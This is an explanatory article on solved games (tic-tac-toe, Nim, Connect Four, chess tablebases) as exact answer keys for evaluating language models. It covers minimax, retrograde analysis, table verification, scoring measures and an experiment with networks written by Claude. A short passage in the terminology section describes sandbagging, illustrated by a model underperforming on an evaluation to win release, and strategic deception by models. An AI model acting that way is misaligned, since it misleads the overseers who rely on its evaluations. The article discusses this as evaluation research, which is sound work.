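# Solved games as exact tests for language model alignment research

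## What a solved game is and why alignment researchers use one

A solved game is a game whose result under perfect play is known, from a proof or a computer calculation. Tic-tac-toe, for example, ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Computers have also solved much larger games, including Othello, which *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved to be a draw. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. They use solved games to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are usually more interested in having known correct answers to check against than in strong play, because most questions about language models have no such answers.

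In ordinary language, the claim that a model knows some fact, that a change to its internal state made it more polite, or that it has just lied depends on someone's judgement. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* while trying to split a model's internal activity into meaningful parts. Nobody has a list of the parts a good method should find, so the results can't be checked against one. Earlier work used indirect measures instead, such as how closely the parts add up to the original activity or how well a second language model could describe them.

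The second kind of claim is usually judged by another model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of pushing a model towards a chosen concept, most of which alter its internal state. GPT-4o-mini then scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept appeared in it. To support this scoring, the paper cites an earlier check in which five people each rated 30 replies. The people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57 and with the model's at 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate. *MetaSteer* (2026) adds that such studies typically rely on a single judge, sometimes from the same model family that supplied the training or test data, which could bias the scores towards whatever that family favours.

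Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges over about 541,000 verdicts. One of their test sets, MT-Bench, consists of paired chatbot replies that human experts had compared. A judge that agreed with the experts 85% of the time there scored only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement the researchers observed and p_e is the agreement they would expect by chance. The 85% also leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, so chance may not explain the whole gap. Two of the judges gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, but clearly favoured replies based on their position. On a set whose labels record objective correctness, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.875, although the worst stayed at 0.27. Model judges have some use, but the strongest of them did much better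 where the labels recorded a right answer than where they recorded a preference.

Claims about lying are the hardest to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that without them they cannot find out whether a lie detector for models works. Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

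When a game is small enough to enumerate, part of this evaluation doesn't need a judge. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write out ten small game-playing networks number by number, and checked six of them on every position that could arise, up to 104,399 in one game. Correctness is then "decided rather than estimated", and an unlucky sample can't explain a failure. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), Allis described games such as chess as micro worlds, where a small set of rules fixes every possible state, and common sense and natural language play no part. These restrictions make an exact answer key possible, but they also mean that a finding from a game may not carry over to a model working in ordinary language.

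### Value, optimal moves and levels of solution

These games have two players who take turns, a finite number of positions, and no dice or other chance. Both players see everything (perfect information), and one player's win is the other's loss. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that every such game has a definite result under perfect play. Either one player can force a win, or each can avoid losing whatever the other does. A position includes everything needed to continue the game under the rules, such as whose turn it is and, in a game like chess, how often the same arrangement has already occurred.

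The value of a position is the result for the player to move if both sides play perfectly from there: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. When the game is over, the rules give the value directly. For every other position, Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, defines it through the positions one move later:

v(s) = the largest −v(T(s, a)) over all legal moves a

Here s is the position, a is a move and T(s, a) is the resulting position. The minus sign is there because v is always the value for the player to move, and after the move that player is the opponent.

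An optimal move is a legal move that keeps the value of the position. Garrido Merchán writes the condition for a whole strategy at once:

−v(T(s, σ(s))) = v(s) for every position s

The strategy σ (sigma) is a rule that names one legal move for each position, so σ(s) is the move it names in position s. T(s, σ(s)) is the board after that move, and v(T(s, σ(s))) is the value of that board to the opponent, who moves next. The minus sign converts this to the value for the player who just moved. The right side, v(s), is the value of the position to that player before the move. If the two sides are equal, the move lost no value. The left side can be lower than the right but never higher, because v(s) already assumes the best move.

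Tic-tac-toe illustrates the condition. Suppose X opens in a corner and it is O's turn. With perfect play the game is still a draw, so v(s) = 0. If O takes the centre, the new position is worth 0 to X, and −0 = 0, so the move is optimal. If O takes any other square, X can force a win. The new position is then worth +1 to X, so the left side is −1, which does not equal v(s), and the move is not optimal because it turns a draw into a loss.

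Several moves in the same position can pass the test. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves keep the draw, so an answer key that listed only one would wrongly fail the other eight. Takizawa stores one move per position, chosen by a fixed tie-breaking rule, which doesn't change the positions' values. The optimal moves also depend on how the game is scored. In Othello, they may differ depending on whether the result is the margin of discs or just a win, draw or loss. If the only values are win, draw and loss, a quick win counts the same as a slow one.

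How much of a game someone has solved is a separate matter, and the usual terms for it come from Allis's thesis.

- A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when the value of the starting position is known, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, is the standard example. It cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but the argument does not reveal a single winning move.
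- *Weakly solved* means that there is also a strategy for each player that secures at least that value from the start.
- For a *strongly solved* game there is such a strategy from every legal position.

Allis required that the strategy for a weakly or strongly solved game run on reasonable resources, meaning something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes a move. Without this condition, chess would count as solved, because a program could in principle search the entire game.

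The difference between a weak and a strong solution matters a great deal for testing language models, because they blunder, and a weak solution need not contain values for the positions that follow a blunder. Allis points out that a player with a weak solution of tic-tac-toe only has to draw every game and may miss a win that the opponent offers. Takizawa has proposed a level in between, *semi-strongly solved*, which covers every position that can arise when at least one side keeps to the stored optimal moves. That would be enough to mark a language model's games against a perfect opponent, but not a game between two models that both blunder.

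### Three kinds of reference answer

The "right answer" a researcher takes from a board game can be any of three things, which differ in reliability.

The exact board state consists of the true position and the legal moves. A short program can work out both by replaying the game under its rules, so the game doesn't have to be solved, and the exact state is available for chess and Go as well as tic-tac-toe. Much of the work described as using games with known answers needs only this. Karvonen and colleagues turned the chessboard into 768 yes-or-no questions, one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares (such as whether there is a white knight on f3), and the Othello board into 128. They left strategic properties out of the Othello tests because their model had learned from 20 million games of random legal moves rather than good play. The chess tests did include some strategic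 properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. The rules determine whether a pin exists, but the researchers chose which properties to test, and they acknowledge that their preconceptions affect the scores.

Exact values are available only where somebody has solved all or part of a game. Nagar and Tan (2026) chose tic-tac-toe for *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* because they could get exact values for the whole game. Their program went through every position reachable from the empty board and stored the legal moves and the best moves for each. In chess, exact values are available for positions with at most seven pieces, and programs look them up in stored tables called tablebases.

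For the rest of chess, researchers fall back on engine judgement, the score that a strong chess program gives a position after searching some way ahead. These programs play far better than any human, and their scores are usually a good guide, but they are estimates that a longer search can change. If an engine rates a model's recommended move slightly below another, that is weak evidence of bad advice, since both moves may lead to the same result. A tablebase can prove the advice wrong by showing that the move turns a win into a loss.

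The first thing to check in any experiment with games is whether the researchers used board state, engine evaluations or exact values. Board state is enough to test whether a model keeps track of the pieces. To show that a model turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, researchers need exact values, or else they have to acknowledge that they are relying on an engine's estimate.

### Terms from language-model research

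A language model reads text as a series of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in a game transcript, a move. Training sets the model's weights. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes as it turns an input into a prediction, and they change with every input. The Othello model that Karvonen and colleagues studied has eight layers of computation and represents each token inside them with 512 numbers.

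A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from the activations, such as whether a given square holds a black disc. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Training and testing a probe require true labels, which the exact board state supplies. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information. Researchers need further evidence to show that the model has a *world model*, meaning an internal representation of the game state that it uses to choose its output.

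*Sparse autoencoders* need no labels. They are networks that learn to rebuild each set of activations from a large stock of features, with only a few switched on at a time:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

In this formula, x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed direction for one feature, each f(x) is how strongly that feature is on for this input (zero for most features), and b is a constant. Training penalises poor reconstruction and too much feature activity. Someone then has to find out what each feature stands for. In the chess model, one feature responded when the player to move had a knight on f3.

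In *steering*, the researcher changes a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. One of the simpler methods Yang and colleagues tested averages the activations over examples that express a concept, subtracts the average over examples that do not, and adds the difference to the running model's activations at a chosen strength.

*Reinforcement learning* gives each of a model's answers a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When a program can check the answers, researchers call the rewards verifiable. Nagar and Tan rewarded their models for making legal moves and using the right answer format. In one version of the training, they also rewarded the models for choosing a best move from their table.

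*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability. Smith and colleagues describe a model that does badly on an evaluation because it reasons that a weak result makes its release more likely. Exact values can show that a move was bad, but not that it was deliberate, because a model that could not find a better move may play the same one.

Smith and colleagues study strategic *deception*, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. A model that is simply mistaken does not meet that definition, and one that is playing a part may not either. When a test prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President, the model assured him that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture, as a novelist might. Prompts can also change what a model appears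 to believe. When told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini kept to this so firmly that Smith and colleagues doubt it was lying. A solved game lets researchers check whether "this move wins" is true, but they still have to establish by other means what the model believed about the move and why it recommended it.

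## How the exact answers are computed

To check whether "this move wins" is true, a researcher needs a program that can follow the game to its end, or a table of such a program's results. Both rely on *minimax*, a method that works out values backwards from the end of the game, assuming that each player always chooses their own best move.

### Minimax on a tic-tac-toe position

Number the squares of a tic-tac-toe board from 1 to 9, row by row. X has squares 1, 2 and 6, O has squares 3, 4 and 5, and it is X's turn:

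```
X  X  O
O  O  X
7  8  9
```

X can no longer complete a line. O needs only square 7 to complete the diagonal 3-5-7. A minimax program tries each of X's moves in turn.

- If X plays 7, O must take 8 or 9 and X takes the square that remains. Neither player gets a line in either case, so the move is worth 0 to X.
- If X plays 8, O can win at once on 7 or let X draw by playing 9. Minimax assumes that O takes the win, so the move is worth −1 to X.
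- If X plays 9, O again wins on 7, and the move is worth −1. The draw that would follow from O playing 8 makes no difference.

X chooses the largest of 0, −1 and −1, so the value of the position is 0 and 7 is the only optimal move. A language model that plays 8 turns a draw into a loss, even if its opponent then overlooks the win.

### Searching fewer positions

Counting the starting position, the program has examined 14 positions, but it could have reached the same answer with 10. Suppose it tries 7 first and finds that X can draw. It then tries 8, and the first reply it examines is O playing 7 and winning. That reply already makes 8 worse than 7 for X, so the program can skip O's other reply and everything after it. It can do the same for 9.

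This is *alpha-beta pruning*. As it searches, the program keeps two numbers: alpha, the result that one player can already secure, and beta, the most that the other player will allow. It abandons a line of play once that line can no longer change the result. The answer is the same as full minimax would give, but the amount of searching avoided depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. A program that tried 8 and 9 before 7, and looked at O's winning reply last each time, would examine all 14 positions. The solver in Böck's *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) therefore starts with moves that are near the centre or create threats.

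Programs also save work by storing each position's value in a *transposition table* and looking it up when the position recurs. In the example, X on 7, O on 9 and X on 8 gives the same full board as X on 8, O on 9 and X on 7, so the 14 positions include only 12 different ones. Böck's table has room for about 268 million entries, and new entries overwrite old ones.

Such tables can introduce errors if the program confuses two positions that share an entry. *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs* explains that this rarely matters in play because one of the players usually has a better alternative, so the wrong value disappears within a few levels of the search. Occasionally a wrong value reaches the top of the search, which is acceptable in a chess program but not in an answer key, so a solver has to store enough of each position to tell it apart from the others.

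Symmetry reduces the work further. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change its value, so the nine opening moves reduce to a corner, an edge and the centre. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into upright columns and try to line up four, only the left-right mirror image is equivalent. A chess position without pawns or castling rights keeps its value under all eight rotations and reflections. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994) lists 28,056 positions with a white king and rook against a black king. That is almost exactly an eighth of the 223,944 such positions that are legal with Black to move, as expected if the dataset keeps one position from each equivalent set.

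### Working backwards from checkmate

Forward search works well when every move fills a square, because the game has to end. Connect Four, for example, lasts at most 42 moves. In a chess endgame the pieces can move back and forth indefinitely, so programs instead use *retrograde analysis*, which starts from finished games. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* credits the idea to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1965. Thomas Ströhlein computed some of the first tables for his doctoral thesis in 1970.

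For a king and rook against a lone king, with White holding the rook, the procedure is as follows.

1. List every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Among the positions with White to move, mark each one where at least one move leads to a marked position.
4. Among the positions with Black to move, mark each one where Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position.
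5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round adds nothing new.

Hurd (2005), in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, defines the same sets in logic. In slightly simplified notation:

W(n) = positions where some White move leads into B(n)

B(n + 1) = B(n), plus positions where Black can move and every move leads into W(n)

B(0) contains the checkmates. B(n) contains the positions with Black to move in which White can force mate within n further moves, and W(n) contains those with White to move in which mate takes at most n + 1. These definitions apply minimax, since White needs only some move that preserves the forced mate, but every Black reply must still allow it. Positions added after B(0) must give Black a legal move, which excludes stalemates because they are draws. A lone king can never win, so every position still unmarked at the end is a draw.

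A capture leads to an endgame with fewer pieces, so programmers have to build the tables for smaller endgames first. Captures can also make it hard to know when the program should stop. With a king, queen and rook against a king, White never needs more than six moves to win, and Hurd's program found no new wins after the sixth round. But Black might capture the queen, and White may then need 16 moves to win with the rook alone, so the program had to run for 16 rounds to prove that it had not missed any wins.

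Pawns complicate the computation because they can promote to a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and each choice leads to another endgame. In its announcement *Op1*, the free chess site Lichess gives the example of a king, rook and three pawns against a king, rook and pawn. A correct table for this endgame requires 175 eight-piece endgames that can arise through promotion. Allowing promotion only to queens would cut this number to eight, but some of the table's values would be wrong.

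### Why two correct tables can lead to different moves

Most chess tables store a distance as well as a win, draw or loss, so that a program can make progress towards the win. Lichess compares three ways of measuring it:

- *Depth to mate* is the number of moves to checkmate.
- *Depth to conversion* is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win.
- *Depth to zeroing* is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or pawn move that keeps the win.

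Suppose one move forces mate in 12 without any captures, while another wins a rook immediately but takes 15 moves to mate. A program that minimises depth to mate plays the first, and one that minimises depth to conversion takes the rook. Both moves keep the value at +1, so both are optimal. Tamplin and Haworth note in *Chess Endgames* that depth to mate is the most common measure but not the most effective one in use.

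The main reason to count to the next capture or pawn move is the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw if neither has occurred in the last fifty moves by each side. The fastest route to mate may exceed this limit when a slower one would not. Lichess considers depth to zeroing, computed with the rule in force, the only one of the three measures that reliably avoids such draws, although it can produce pawn moves that look unnatural to people.

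The fifty-move rule can change a chess position's value. If White can force mate but needs 60 moves without a capture or pawn move, a table that ignores the rule records a win and one that applies it records a draw. Researchers therefore have to say which rules their table uses before they call a model's answer false.

*Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* (Hurd and Haworth, 2010) gives an example of a program that misreads a correct depth-to-zeroing table as depth to mate. White's queen can capture a rook for free, but the program gives check after check instead. It always moves towards the lower number, and the count is low just before the capture and higher just after it, when it restarts for the new endgame. A researcher who accepted only the move with the lowest number as correct could make a similar mistake and mark a model down for taking the rook. Checking whether the move keeps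 the value of the position avoids this.

### Checking the answer table

A table can also be wrong, and a test based on it would then count the table's mistakes as the model's. Garrido Merchán guarded against this when testing networks on the king-and-rook endgame by computing the table with a program that shared no code with the networks. The program found 175,168 legal positions with White to move and 223,944 with Black to move. Black loses in 201,700 of the latter. In the other 22,244, Black is in stalemate or can capture the undefended rook.

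Hurd had published the same figures, with White winning all 175,168 positions with White to move and 201,700 of the 223,944 with Black to move. The longest mate takes 16 moves in both programs' results, which agrees with Ströhlein's thesis, whose results Haworth reviews in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (2020). Ströhlein measured depth to conversion, which equals depth to mate in this endgame because White has nothing to capture and no pawn to promote.

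Comparing totals would reveal most mistakes in the rules or the algorithm, since two independent programs are unlikely to miscount by the same amount, but matching totals don't prove that every entry matches. For a stronger check, Hurd wrote the rules of chess, without pawns or castling, as about 60 definitions in formal logic. He then used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the table follows from those definitions. The result still depends on the definitions matching the rulebook and the checking software working correctly. The proofs for all pawnless endgames with up to four pieces took just over five hours, but the method would not scale to much larger tables.

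Hurd and Haworth's survey of past errors shows why endgame tables should be checked independently of the program that generated them. One table generator failed to record some positions that were already lost. The bug affected seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and then many six-piece tables before anyone noticed. The creator of another widely used set ran a separate check on each table, but the checking program shared 80% of its code with the generator. When the team that later solved checkers compared its endgame tables with a completely independent set, it found errors in both. The team also encountered faulty compilers, processors and memory. Even so, Hurd and Haworth conclude that errors in published tables have been few and mostly temporary.

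Comparisons also require an agreed definition of a legal position. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy, gave an example of a long win from a new chess table. Another user pointed out that the position could never arise in a game because two knights were giving check at once. De Man had noticed this too, but kept such positions so that his totals would stay comparable with other programmers' totals. "Every legal position" in a chess table therefore includes some that no game can reach.

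### Which games have been solved

The games researchers use differ greatly in size and in how much of their solution is available. In the table below, the position counts for tic-tac-toe and Nim come from Garrido Merchán, and those for chess come from Lichess.

| Game | Positions | Result from the start | Level of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 with a move still to play | Draw | Strongly solved |
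| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | Depends on the piles | Strongly solved by a formula (1901) |
| Connect Four, 7 × 6 | 4.53 × 10¹² | First player wins | Solved in 1988, strongly in 1995; complete table in 2025 |
| Checkers, 8 × 8 | About 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | Weakly solved (2007) |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | About 10²⁸ | Draw | Weakly solved (2023) |
| Chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Varies | Strongly solved, apart from castling |
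| Chess, eight pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | Varies | Partly solved |
| Chess, full game | Too many to enumerate | Unknown | Unsolved |

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton found in 1901 that the winner can be determined without a search, by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the 1s in each column. The player to move loses exactly when every column has an even number of 1s. Piles of 1, 2 and 4 are 001, 010 and 100, so each column contains a single 1 and the player to move can win. The winning move reduces the pile of 4 to 3, which leaves 001, 010 and 011, with an even number of 1s in every column. Garrido Merchán's solver gave the same result as the rule in all 512 positions.

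James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in October 1988, 15 days apart. In 1995 John Tromp stored the value of every position after eight moves. Programs can solve later positions in seconds, so his database amounted to a strong solution. A table of every position still seemed impractical. Researchers estimated in 2014 that computing one would take 93 days on a machine with 192 GB of memory.

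Böck solved Connect Four in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory. The program stores each set of positions as a *binary decision diagram*, a network of yes-or-no questions about the board, which lets it process the whole set at once. It first builds the set of positions that can arise after each number of moves up to 42. Then it works back from the full boards and divides each set into wins, draws and losses. A further search using these results confirmed that the first player wins on the 41st move of the game by starting in the centre.

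Many researchers instead use a solver by Pascal Pons, which uses alpha-beta search with stored positions and an opening book. It gives both the result and the exact number of moves needed to reach it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) used the solver's output as the correct answers when testing game-playing programs.

These answers hold only for one size of board. Tromp reports in *John's Connect Four Playground* that the second player wins on an 8 × 8 board, and that the winning first moves on boards six columns wide are never in the middle. Garrido Merchán completely solved two small boards in 2026. The first player wins Connect Four on a board of four columns and five rows where three in a row wins. The first player loses Othello on a 4 × 4 board, although the game is a draw on the full-size board.

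Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007, after 18 years of computation on up to 200 computers at a time. Their solution includes a database of the 39 trillion positions with at most ten pieces, about one in 13 million of all legal positions. The rest is only a proof that both players can secure a draw from the start. Some papers overstate the result. Garrido Merchán, for example, calls checkers "completely solved" and describes a 237-gigabyte database that covers all 39 trillion legal positions.

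Takizawa's solution of Othello has the same limit. The paper gives one perfect game and a guarantee that if either player departs from it, the software can take the other side and get at least a draw.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of tables for chess positions with up to seven pieces, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Lichess has since added part of the eight-piece set, computed by Marc Bourzutschky. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. These make up about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but roughly half of those that people reach in games. One comes from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move, which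 the table confirms in a single lookup.

In May 2026 de Man released a program that can generate the remaining eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. The first two were for six knights against a lone king and for four knights against two rooks. The statistics for the second matched Bourzutschky's exactly. There are 2,520 eight-piece tables. De Man estimates that the largest ones without pawns would take about 12 days each, and those with one pawn about a month.

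### What a solution costs to store and query

Training a model on correct moves can require millions of labelled positions, so the amount of computation each label takes matters as much as whether the game has been solved. Tic-tac-toe labels take almost no computation because the entire table fits easily in memory, and Nim doesn't need a table.

Böck's Connect Four table takes up 89.6 GB, or about one byte for every 50 positions. Fifty yes-or-no variables describe each position, so looking up a position takes at most 50 steps in a diagram. Finding every optimal move also requires looking up the position after each legal move, and there are at most seven.

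Distances take longer to compute. Böck computed them for all 184,275 positions that can arise after eight moves and still need a search, which took five hours and 11 minutes on 16 cores. At that rate, a million positions would take about 28 hours. Positions from later in the game would take much less time, and a researcher who needs only wins, draws and losses can skip this search.

For chess, Lichess offers an online query service and the files themselves. Its partial eight-piece set occupies 63 TiB, and the developers sent it across the Atlantic on three hard drives because they had no fast internet connection at home. To answer a query, the server guesses which side is winning, calculates where the entry should be, finds the compressed block that contains it and unpacks just enough to read the value. A wrong guess requires a second lookup, as does every draw. The server also looks up the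 position after each legal move, and a player with a king and rook can have as many as 22. For millions of labels, a local copy of a smaller table is far more practical than a remote service.

De Man expects a complete eight-piece set to need between 1.5 and 2 petabytes, up to about 30 times as much as the partial set. After generating the first tables, de Man thought the computation looked feasible and saw hosting as the main obstacle, asking "who wants to host 2 PB of data".

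In checkers and Othello, most positions from the middle of the game have no stored value. Researchers who want exact labels must use either positions near the end, which a table or a complete search can cover, or positions on the lines of play that the solution includes. Either choice gives the model a narrower set of positions than occurs in ordinary games.

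## Scoring a model's play, from single moves to whole games

Even with exact values, a researcher has to decide what to count. The experiments below use five measures, and a player can do well on one and badly on another.

- The *legal-move rate* is the share of a model's answers that are moves the rules allow. It needs only the board state.
- The *share of optimal moves* is the share of answers that keep the value of the position.
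- The *value lost per move* also records how bad each mistake was.
- *Distance to mate* shows whether a move in a won chess endgame brings checkmate any closer.
- The *result against a perfect opponent* scores the whole game.

The value lost follows from the condition for an optimal move, where v(T(s, a)) is the value to the opponent:

value lost = v(s) + v(T(s, a))

An optimal move has a penalty of 0. The penalty is 1 for turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and 2 for turning a win into a loss. In the tic-tac-toe example, O turns a draw into a loss by not taking the centre after a corner opening, so the penalty is 1.

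A model can make only legal moves and still play terribly. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested small language models on a new strategy game. When the models had to pick from a numbered list of legal actions, they made no illegal moves, but they lost every game to a rule-based player and most games to a player that moved at random. They seem to have chosen largely by an action's position in the list. When the same models had to write their own actions instead, about 98% of their answers were invalid.

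### Correcting for lucky guesses

The share of optimal moves has a different weakness, because a random player can also score well on it. The probability that a random legal move is optimal is the number of optimal moves divided by the number of legal ones. On an empty tic-tac-toe board, all nine moves are optimal. After a corner opening, only one of the eight replies is. When one square is left, the model gets full marks for any legal answer because there is only one legal move.

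Lost positions cause the same problem. If every move loses, every move keeps the value at −1 and counts as optimal. A model that blunders into a lost position on its second move and then plays at random can finish the game with only one recorded mistake.

A simple correction is to measure how much of the gap between chance and perfection the model has closed:

skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

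This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Nagar and Tan applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that they had trained on tic-tac-toe. With at most two legal moves left, the model chose a best move 83.1% of the time, and with five or more it managed only 63.6%. It looks as though the model had learned the easy positions first. But a random player would score 76.0% in the positions with few moves and 39.2% in those with many:

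(83.1 − 76.0) / (100 − 76.0) = 7.1 / 24.0 ≈ 30%

(63.6 − 39.2) / (100 − 39.2) = 24.4 / 60.8 ≈ 40%

After the correction, the model does better on the open boards. The number of best moves similarly distorts raw accuracy. The same model was right 62.1% of the time when a position had one best move and 86.9% when it had two or more.

The corrected score compares the model with a player that always moves legally, so a model that makes many illegal moves can score below zero. The score also depends on the answer key. Nagar and Tan's key ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so it marks some moves wrong even though they keep the value of the position. Their figures are therefore not quite the share of optimal moves as defined here, and they are comparable only with figures from studies that used the same rule.

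### What a game against a perfect opponent proves

Exact values also make it possible to say what the result of a whole game proves. Take every value from the model's side. Each of the model's own moves then keeps the value or lowers it, and each of its opponent's moves keeps the value or raises it. Adding up all the changes from the first move to the last gives:

result = value at the start − value the model lost + value the opponent lost

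A perfect opponent loses no value, so the last term is zero. Tic-tac-toe starts at 0, so if the model draws, it lost no value and all its moves were optimal. In Connect Four the first player starts at +1, so a model that moves first and beats a perfect opponent also played optimally throughout. If it moves first and loses, it gave away 2, either in one move or in two moves that lost 1 each. If it moves second, it starts at −1 and will lose however well it plays, so the result gives no information about the quality of its play.

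The proof covers only the positions that came up. A perfect opponent that always opens in the centre never tests the reply to a corner opening, and a hundred games against it may all be identical. Because a perfect opponent never makes a mistake, a model playing it at tic-tac-toe never reaches a winning position, so a model that would miss a winning move could still draw every game.

A good result against an imperfect opponent proves much less, because the two sides' mistakes can cancel out. Nagar and Tan's trained model drew all 16 of its games against one of the cheaper commercial models but lost 84 games to stronger ones. In the games it completed, 77% of its moves matched the answer key.

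Starting from every position and trying every legal reply avoids both problems. Garrido Merchán did this for six of the ten networks in the 2026 ladder experiment. That experiment also provides the clearest evidence that good single moves do not guarantee a good game.

### Ten networks written by a language model

Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, wrote all the weights of the ladder's networks from the rules of each game. It could run code and test its work, but it did not train the networks on any data. Each network takes a position and outputs a move in a single pass, without trying any continuations.

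The basic component is a unit that checks whether several conditions all hold. If each x is 1 when its condition is true and 0 when it is false, the unit computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. To detect that X can win on square 3 of a tic-tac-toe board, the conditions are that X holds square 1, X holds square 2 and square 3 is empty. If all three hold, the unit outputs 3 − 2 = 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. The network then adds up a score for each move. A winning move counts at least a hundred times as much as a blocking move, a blocking move at least a hundred times as much as the next priority, and so on, so a lower priority never outweighs a higher one.

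These rules of thumb are sometimes wrong. When a game was small enough to solve, Claude compared the rules with the exact values and stored the right move for each position where they failed. The number of stored exceptions measures how far the rules fell short of perfect play.

The ladder has five levels with two unrelated games on each, to separate the effect of a level from the quirks of one game.

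| Game | Check | Stored exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles | Every position | 0 of 512 | Perfect |
| Wythoff's game, two piles | Every position | 57 of 64 | Perfect |
| Tic-tac-toe | Every position | 80 of 4,520 | Perfect |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 | Every position | 556 of 4,095 | Perfect |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5, three in a row | Every position | 751 of 104,399 | Perfect |
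| Othello, 4 × 4 | Every position | 2,537 of 45,387 | Perfect |
| Connect Four, 7 × 6 | 1,600 games | None | Lost every game to a searching opponent |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | 1,600 games | None | Lost every game to a searching opponent |
| King and rook against king | Every legal position and 3,000 games | None | Mated in 0.57% of games |
| King and queen against king | Every legal position and 3,000 games | None | Mated in 9.13% of games |

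The paired games often needed very different numbers of exceptions. Wythoff's game resembles Nim, but a player may also take the same number from both piles. Its winning rule involves the golden ratio, which this kind of network can't compute exactly for arbitrarily large piles, so the network has to store the answers. In Dots and Boxes, the most obvious rule of thumb is to complete a box whenever possible, but it is sometimes better to leave one.

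The full-size boards had no exact values to draw exceptions from, so the networks had only their rules. The Connect Four network won over 99% of its games against a random player, and the Othello network won about 87%. Both lost all 800 games against a program that looked a few moves ahead. The paper's abstract attributes these losses to search alone, saying the opponent judged positions the same way but looked two moves ahead. In the experiments, however, the opponents used separately written methods of judging positions and looked four moves ahead in Connect Four and three in Othello. Search was probably the main reason the opponents won, but it was not the only difference.

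The gap between single-move and whole-game scores is largest in the chess endgames. Garrido Merchán checked each network in every legal position where it could be its turn to move, then had it play 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the reply that was worst for the network.

| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 100% | 100% |
| Mates in one found | 84.9% | 100% |
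| Moves that brought mate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Games that ended in mate | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5% of its games, and most of its other games reached the 40-move limit. Giving more weight to checks helped it find immediate mates but made its games longer, because many checks only chase the king around the board.

The share of optimal moves would not reveal the queen network's failure. White, to move, can win from every legal position in this endgame, so any move that avoids stalemate and doesn't leave the queen to be captured keeps the win. The network chose such a move in all 144,508 positions. It therefore lost no value on any move, but it failed to mate in 91% of its games within the limit of 30 moves, three times as many as the longest mate requires. This could not happen in tic-tac-toe, because the game soon ends. In a chess endgame,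 a researcher also has to measure whether the player is making progress.

### Why the endgame networks failed

A separate attempt by Claude Opus 5 rules out one possible explanation, that a network answering in a single pass cannot represent a long plan. Claude's rule-based networks could force mate against every defence from 8.66% of positions with the rook and 29.16% with the queen. It then built a second version of each, replacing the rules of thumb with stored distances to mate. These versions forced mate from every legal position and never needed more than the theoretical maximum of 16 moves with the rook and ten with the queen.

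The same kind of network can therefore play both endgames perfectly, but Claude could not find a compact set of rules that did so without solving the game first. The table-based networks don't plan either, since they only look up distances that a program had already worked out. Their perfect score shows why it is risky to infer ability from results, because a player that has memorised every answer can make the same moves as one that works each answer out.

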